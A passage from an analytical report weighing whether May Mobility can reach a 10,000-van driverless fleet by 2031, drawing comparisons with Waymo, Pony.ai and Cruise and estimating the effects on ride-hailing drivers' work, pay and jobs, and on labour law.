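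Waymo started slowly because it first had to make its software reliable in dense cities and work through California's permits, even though vehicles were available. In 2018, it announced deals for up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans and up to 20,000 Jaguar I-PACE electric cars, and it expected the Jaguars within the first two years of its driverless service with them. Six years later, it was running less than 1% of the combined number.

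Waymo's deals for "up to" a set number of vehicles are the closest precedent for May's announcement. Waymo fell far short of those numbers, even though it had signed with the carmakers, had Alphabet's money and was further along technically than anyone else. The words "up to" committed it to very little. May's target also carries no penalty for falling short, and no carmaker has confirmed it.

Once Waymo's driving was good enough, vehicles and factories mattered more. Jaguar stopped making the I-PACE at the end of 2024, so Waymo had to work through a last batch while it prepared its next vehicle. In 2025, Waymo opened a plant in Mesa, Arizona, with the manufacturer Magna to fit its sensors and computers. Waymo said the plant could eventually equip tens of thousands of vehicles a year. May Mobility might face the same problems in the same order, and its base vehicle could go out of production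 just as its fleet begins to grow quickly.

May's illustrative schedule reaches 700 vans in mid-2029 and 2,500 about 11 months later. Waymo took 15 months to grow that much, so May would have to be faster, though not unreasonably so. May would then have about 19 months to grow from 2,500 vans to 10,000, which is harder. Waymo had not reached 10,000 by the time of its 2026 recall.

Waymo also concentrated its fleet, with 2,500 cars in five metropolitan areas in November 2025, an average of 500 in each. At that average, 10,000 vans would be spread over 20 areas. May Mobility now has commercial services in three American locations, and only Atlanta is a large city, so it would have to open about five big-city services a year from 2028. Each would need its own map, depot and trained staff, as well as a period with operators on board.

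### Why May could grow quickly

The best argument that May can grow fast is that it doesn't have to do everything Waymo did. Waymo paid for most of its cars and spent years proving to regulators, insurers and the public that driverless taxis could work. May can build on that work, and some American cities already have robotaxis, charging depots and police officers who know how to stop a driverless car.

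Partners would also pay for the vans, so May's limited cash would not have to restrict the fleet's size. If ten partners each bought 1,000 vans, none would need Alphabet's resources. Rental companies already look after large fleets. In 2025, Avis agreed to manage Waymo's cars in Dallas, which shows an established company will take on the cleaning, charging and parking.

The van already exists too, so May doesn't have to wait for a carmaker to design a new model, and the factory has spare capacity. Somebody still has to add the backup systems. If Volkswagen installed them on its own production line, the partners could expand simply by ordering more vans.

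Working with several ride-hailing platforms should help May find passengers. Waymo had to build up its own app in its first cities, while May can start with people who already use Uber, Lyft or Grab. May could also move vans to another platform if one lost interest.

Pony.ai is the strongest evidence that this approach can work. It is independent and relies on carmakers for its vehicles, yet its fleet grew about sixfold between the end of 2024 and May 2026. It has also begun to let partners pay for some of its fleet. If May had 200 vans running well without operators at the end of 2028 and then matched Pony.ai's best yearly growth rate for three years, it would have almost 16,000.

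### Why May may not

Pony.ai already had several years of driverless experience in some of China's biggest cities when that growth began. It also worked with carmakers, including Toyota and GAC, on vehicles for mass production. May has a few driverless services, mostly in small places, and no announced agreement with Volkswagen. Pony.ai grew by a factor of more than 3.7 for one year and then slowed, whereas May would need three such years in a row.

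Relying on partners also adds delays. A company that owns its fleet can decide to buy 1,000 vehicles and start work. May has to persuade each partner, which must then arrange loans, sites and insurance and might want to try 50 vans for a year first. If every partner runs such a trial, few large orders will arrive before 2030. May could speed up orders by guaranteeing the vans' earnings, but it would then take on the risk its business model is meant to avoid.

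A serious crash can also stop a fleet's growth suddenly. General Motors' Cruise had about 950 robotaxis when it recalled them in November 2023, after a crash in San Francisco. Cruise never rebuilt its driverless service, and General Motors, a much richer owner than May has, stopped funding the business in December 2024. A serious crash in 2029 or 2030 would come when May needed its partners to place their largest orders.

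More robotaxis will also compete for passengers by then. If Waymo and Uber's other suppliers reach a city first, May's vans will start with fewer riders, and partners will have less reason to buy them. May could go to smaller cities instead, where it has more experience, but each can support fewer vans.

On this evidence, 10,000 vans by the end of 2031 is possible but unlikely. May would have to deliver on time in 2028, remove the operators soon afterwards and then grow faster than Waymo has. A fleet in the hundreds or low thousands is more plausible, and would still be much larger than the one May runs now.

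The Uber service in Arlington, due by the end of March 2027, will be an early test of May's schedule. It needs only a small number of Siennas, in a city May has worked in since 2021. If that launch is delayed again, the dates for a new van will be hard to believe.

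## What the fleet would mean for drivers and other workers

If May Mobility reached its target, its 10,000 driverless vans could do the work of roughly 14,000 to 56,000 ride-hailing drivers. That is a small share of the drivers in the United States, but the lost work would be mainly in the cities where the vans ran.

### How much driving the vans could do

An hour of a van's time on an app replaces about an hour of a driver's, provided that both carry passengers for the same share of it. That seems roughly right. Streetsblog USA's *Robot Cars Archives* lists a study from June 2026 which found that driverless taxis spend as much time without passengers as ordinary taxis do. The number of drivers whose work the fleet could do is then:

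$$D = \frac{7 \times N \times h}{w}$$

N is the number of vans, h is the average number of hours each is in service per day, and w is the number of hours a driver works per week. May Mobility has not published its planned hours, so the table uses 8 hours a day as a low figure and 16 as a high one. Some drivers work a 40-hour week, but many drive part time.

| Hours in service per van per day | Drivers working 40 hours a week | Drivers working 20 hours a week |
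|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14,000 | 28,000 |
| 16 | 28,000 | 56,000 |

Counting rides gives a similar answer. If each van gave as many rides as a Waymo car, the fleet would give 1.3 million a week. That is nearly four times Waymo's California average in September 2026, which *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) puts at 357,000 a week. Drivers completing two trips an hour would need 650,000 hours to give 1.3 million rides, the work of 32,500 people at 20 hours a week.

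The best public count of American drivers, a chart in NBER's *Rideshare Entry and Taxi Industry Employment*, is old. It shows about 200,000 workers in 2013, when ride-hailing was still small, and more than 1.2 million in 2019. The increase suggests there are about a million ride-hailing drivers, so the fleet could do the work of 1.4% to 5.6% of them. If the loss were spread evenly, each driver would lose about 34 to 67 minutes of work a week.

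The effect on drivers would be uneven. If May put 500 vans in each of 20 American cities, they could do the work of 700 to 2,800 drivers in each. London has nearly 15,000 black cab drivers and 105,000 private-hire drivers, according to The Irish Times' *Robotaxis are coming for important jobs and immigrants will bear the brunt* (2026). If all 10,000 vans were in one city with that many drivers, they could do the work of 12% to 47% of those drivers. Immigrants would lose the most, as the column's title indicates.

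These figures are upper limits for the United States, since May's target is worldwide and the company will probably miss it. A fleet of 1,000 vans would do a tenth as much driving. The figures also measure work, not jobs lost, because robotaxis may attract new passengers and some drivers would keep driving for less money.

### What has happened to drivers' pay

The strongest evidence of harm comes from Wuhan, where the Chinese company Baidu runs its Apollo Go robotaxis. Yu et al. found that robotaxis reduced taxi drivers' average daily income by 10.9% in the short run. They collected more than 200,000 daily observations of drivers and their income, then compared the change in income among drivers exposed to robotaxis with the change in a comparison group over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out anything that affects both groups equally, such as a weak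 economy. In a separate survey, drivers linked robotaxis to longer hours and more stress, and many wanted other work.

This method separates the effect of robotaxis from other causes if the two groups would have followed the same trend without robotaxis. That is harder to be sure of in Wuhan, where Fortune (2024) reported that some ride-hailing drivers had taken up driving after losing jobs in other industries. A wave of new drivers could have hurt some taxi drivers more than others. Apollo Go was also charging far less than human drivers in Wuhan in 2024, so the same number of robotaxis at ordinary fares might have hurt drivers less.

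American studies compare whole cities, which makes it much harder to identify the cause. Gridwise Analytics (2026), which tracks drivers' trips and earnings, used data from 2024 and 2025 to compare five robotaxi cities with the whole country. Trips per hour fell by 5.3% over a year in the robotaxi cities and by 2.6% nationwide. For a driver who completes two trips an hour, a 5.3% fall means one fewer trip every nine hours or so. About half of that decline would probably have happened without robotaxis, since trips per hour also fell nationwide.

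The hourly pay figures in the table come from The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*. The data on platform fees, the share of the fare that Uber or Lyft keeps, is more recent and comes from Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*.

| | Hourly pay, July 2024 to July 2025 | Platform fee rate, second quarter of 2024 to second quarter of 2026 |
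|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | −6.9% | −46.3% |
| Austin | −5.3% | −18.4% |
| Los Angeles | −4.7% | −3.3% |
| Phoenix | −3.8% | −12.9% |
| Atlanta | – | −28.7% |
| National comparison | +1.0% | +6.9% |

Hourly pay fell in all four cities with data while it rose nationally. Robotaxis alone can't explain the 5.3% fall in Austin, because Waymo had only about 100 cars there in mid-2025. A growing number of drivers may also have contributed.

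The fee data for San Francisco, where Waymo is strongest, suggests the opposite. The median fare there stayed at $16.95 over the two years, but the platforms' median fee per trip fell from $3.10 to $1.64 and drivers' quarterly earnings rose by 16%. Uber and Lyft may have cut their fees to keep fares competitive with Waymo's without losing drivers. Some drivers may also have quit, leaving more trips for the rest, or those who stayed may have worked longer hours.

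Los Angeles doesn't fit that explanation well, because Waymo has a large service there too and the fee rate hardly moved. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026), which also uses Gridwise data, reports that drivers in the city have been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived. Gridwise acknowledges that its comparison can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other market factors. It also counts 15 American areas with robotaxis but treats only five as robotaxi cities, so its "rest of the country" includes some places where drivers already compete with robotaxis.

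There is less evidence on how many drivers have quit. A useful precedent is the arrival of Uber and Lyft, whose effect on taxi drivers *Driving the Gig Economy* (Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2024) studied. Low earners became more likely to leave the trade, while high earners mostly stayed. Drivers' earnings fell in cities that didn't limit the number of taxis, but fell less or not at all in more heavily regulated markets. Most American cities don't limit the number of ride-hailing drivers, so robotaxis would probably affect those drivers much as Uber affected taxi drivers in the unregulated cities.

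### When robotaxis enlarge the market

Robotaxis take trips from drivers, but they can also persuade people to ride more often. If robotaxis have a share s of the market, drivers keep their old total only if the whole market grows by:

$$g = \frac{s}{1-s}$$

The research company YipitData estimated that robotaxis had 15% of ride-hailing bookings by value in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix (reported in Darth Sahara, 2026, *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*). If robotaxis take 15% of the market, total bookings have to grow by almost 18% to keep the value of human drivers' bookings from falling.

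*Beyond Automation* (Shen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found growth of about that size among individual customers. It studied a ride-hailing platform that introduced robotaxis at ordinary fares in one district of a large Chinese city in May 2022. Customers could request a robotaxi and a human-driven car at once, and the platform sent whichever suited its network. The researchers compared 5,813 customers who got at least one robotaxi with 9,407 who asked for one but never got it, from four months before the launch to four months after.

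Customers who had ridden in a robotaxi took 23.2% more rides in total and 10.2% more rides that they had requested only from human drivers. For every 100 such customers, that is about 17 extra rides a week, including seven requested only from human drivers. But some of these customers also used other platforms, so part of the gain probably came from drivers on those platforms. Rides also fell slightly in districts without robotaxis.

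The 23.2% figure could be too high. The platform assigned cars to requests almost at random, but customers who started riding more after the launch made more requests and so had more chances to get a robotaxi. Some of the extra riding may therefore have led to the robotaxi rides rather than resulted from them. The researchers checked their results against other groups of customers, which makes this problem less likely but doesn't rule it out.

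American data is more limited. YipitData (2026) used emailed receipts to track established Uber riders in Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Those who had also started using Waymo averaged 25.3 rides in total in the first half of 2026, up from 22.8 a year earlier. Their Uber trips fell at nearly the same rate as those of riders who never used Waymo, which suggests that they mostly added Waymo rides to their usual travel. However, this group included only 268 people, who rode unusually often and had chosen to use Waymo. Total trips fell among the 9,493 riders who hadn't tried it, so growth of 18% across the whole market looks unlikely, although the sample leaves out people who use only Waymo.

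Lower fares have not yet driven much growth in the United States. Waymo's average fare in the Bay Area was $19.69, compared with $17.47 for Uber and $15.47 for Lyft, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Waymo Narrows Price Gap With Uber and Lyft*. Much cheaper robotaxis would enlarge the market, but drivers might not share in the growth. Gridwise Analytics cites a projection by S&P Global that robotaxis will need fares near $1 a mile to make money at scale, compared with about $3.25 a mile for human drivers today. At $1 a mile, a driver who covers nine paid miles an hour would take in $9 an hour before fuel and the platform's fee.

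Drivers are most likely to gain while robotaxis are scarce and share an app with them, because a customer who opens the app hoping for a robotaxi often gets a human driver. May's plan to use Uber and Lyft meets these conditions in its early years. Drivers become less likely to gain once there are enough vans to serve most requests. The effect also depends on how the platform assigns trips. UCLA Anderson Review describes research in which robotaxis could benefit drivers under some dispatching policies.

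Fleet partners will want the opposite policy and will press Uber to send trips to the vans first. In the earlier cost example, a $100,000 van has to recover $60 a day whether it is busy or not, while a driver waiting for a trip costs Uber nothing. If Uber agreed, drivers would get the trips the vans could not cover at busy times. That work would not disappear quickly, because a fleet large enough for Friday night would stand idle on Tuesday morning. Maryland Smith Research's *Why Uber’s Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (2026) also concludes that platforms with human drivers keep a cost advantage for now.

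### Jobs in depots and control centres

Someone still has to do the parts of a driver's job that software can't. In GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025), George Washington University researcher Leah Kaplan says that removing the driver splits the work among remote operators, customer support, maintenance crews and people who handle incidents.

The following estimate assumes that 10,000 vans run 12 hours a day and that staff work 40 hours a week. The workloads are illustrative.

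| Work | Assumption | Full-time jobs | Employer under May's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning and charging | 30 minutes per van per day | 875 | Fleet partner or its contractor |
| Repairs and sensor calibration | 2 hours per van per week | 500 | Fleet partner or its contractor |
| Remote assistance | One person on duty for every 15 vans | 1,400 | Probably May or its contractor |
| Roadside help and customer service | One person on duty for every 50 vans | 420 | Not public |
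| Total | | About 3,200 | |

The fleet could replace 21,000 full-time drivers, the number needed to drive its vans for 12 hours a day. It would create about one-seventh as many jobs.

The number of workers per driverless vehicle varies widely in practice. The New York Times reported in 2023 that General Motors' Cruise had about 1.5 operations workers per vehicle. At that rate, May's fleet would support 15,000 jobs. But if each worker cost $30 an hour, their pay would come to $1,800 per van per week, nearly all of the $1,890 in weekly fares per van in the earlier cost example. A fleet with that many workers would lose money, so partners would have to use fewer workers or not buy the vans at all.

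Waymo uses far fewer remote assistance staff per car. In February 2026 it told Congress that about 70 were on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If May matched that ratio, it would need about 490 remote staff instead of 1,400.

Some drivers move into the new jobs. *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026) reported that former Lyft drivers were cleaning and servicing Waymo's cars. A fixed shift at a depot may be a poor substitute for drivers who chose the work for its flexible hours, though it can offer steadier pay. Remote jobs may be in another city or country. About half of Waymo's remote assistance staff work in the Philippines, and May's first partner for expanding remote support is a Japanese outsourcing company.

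### Unions, platforms and the law

Drivers' groups mostly want to slow the spread of robotaxis or keep a person on board. On 9 January 2026, Uber and Lyft drivers protested outside the California Public Utilities Commission in San Francisco, asking it to take self-driving taxis off the streets on safety grounds (Associated Press, *Lyft and Uber drivers protest Waymo robotaxis as California considers further regulations*, 2026). The Teamsters union has campaigned for laws that require a human operator.

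A drivers' union in Atlanta, where May works with Lyft, blames Waymo for lower pay, according to *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (Landymore, 2026). The claim is plausible but hard to confirm. Gridwise Analytics found lower hourly pay in three robotaxi cities in 2025, and Atlanta was not one of them, though Waymo has expanded since then.

The Minneapolis city council is considering an ordinance that would affect May's plan more directly. It would require a "safety monitor" in each self-driving car, paid at least the minimum wage, according to *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles* (Rogelberg, 2026). At a little over $16 an hour, a monitor would add about $1.80 to each paid mile in the earlier cost example, more than six times what May's partners would save if the van cost half as much. Fleet partners would probably not buy vans for Minneapolis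 if the ordinance passed. The ordinance would not apply to May's service in suburban Eden Prairie, and Texas law prevents Arlington from passing a similar rule.

Uber offers robotaxis on its app but still depends on drivers for most trips, and a robotaxi company with its own app can bypass Uber altogether. In September 2025, Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said he expected the company to have more drivers and couriers over the next five to seven years, but that their jobs would become a real issue in 10 to 15 years. A year later, Uber announced plans to lay off 3,300 people, nearly 10% of its workforce, as competition from robotaxis grew (Gunn, 2026, *Uber to lay off 3,300 employees as competition with robotaxis grow*). The layoffs cover employees, not drivers, who are independent contractors in most of the country. *Uber’s About-Face* (Steinhorn, 2026) describes how the company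 has also sought an alliance with the taxi industry, its longtime rival, because it fears what robotaxis will do to its business.

Recent laws give drivers some bargaining power but do not compensate them for trips lost to robotaxis. California passed a law in October 2025 that lets ride-hailing drivers unionise while remaining contractors. A union could negotiate higher pay per trip, which would help the drivers who remain but also make robotaxis more attractive to the platforms. New York City's council overrode the mayor's veto of a law requiring platforms to have just cause before deactivating a driver, The Rideshare Guy reported. The law protects a driver's account, but a platform can still send most of the trips to robotaxis.

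EconoTimes and Stumpf reported no comment from May about drivers' jobs when the company announced the ID. Buzz plan. May's service in Grand Rapids, Minnesota, had few ride-hailing drivers to displace, but a fleet in a big city would share ride-hailing apps with thousands of them. The first jobs to disappear would be those of May's own safety operators.
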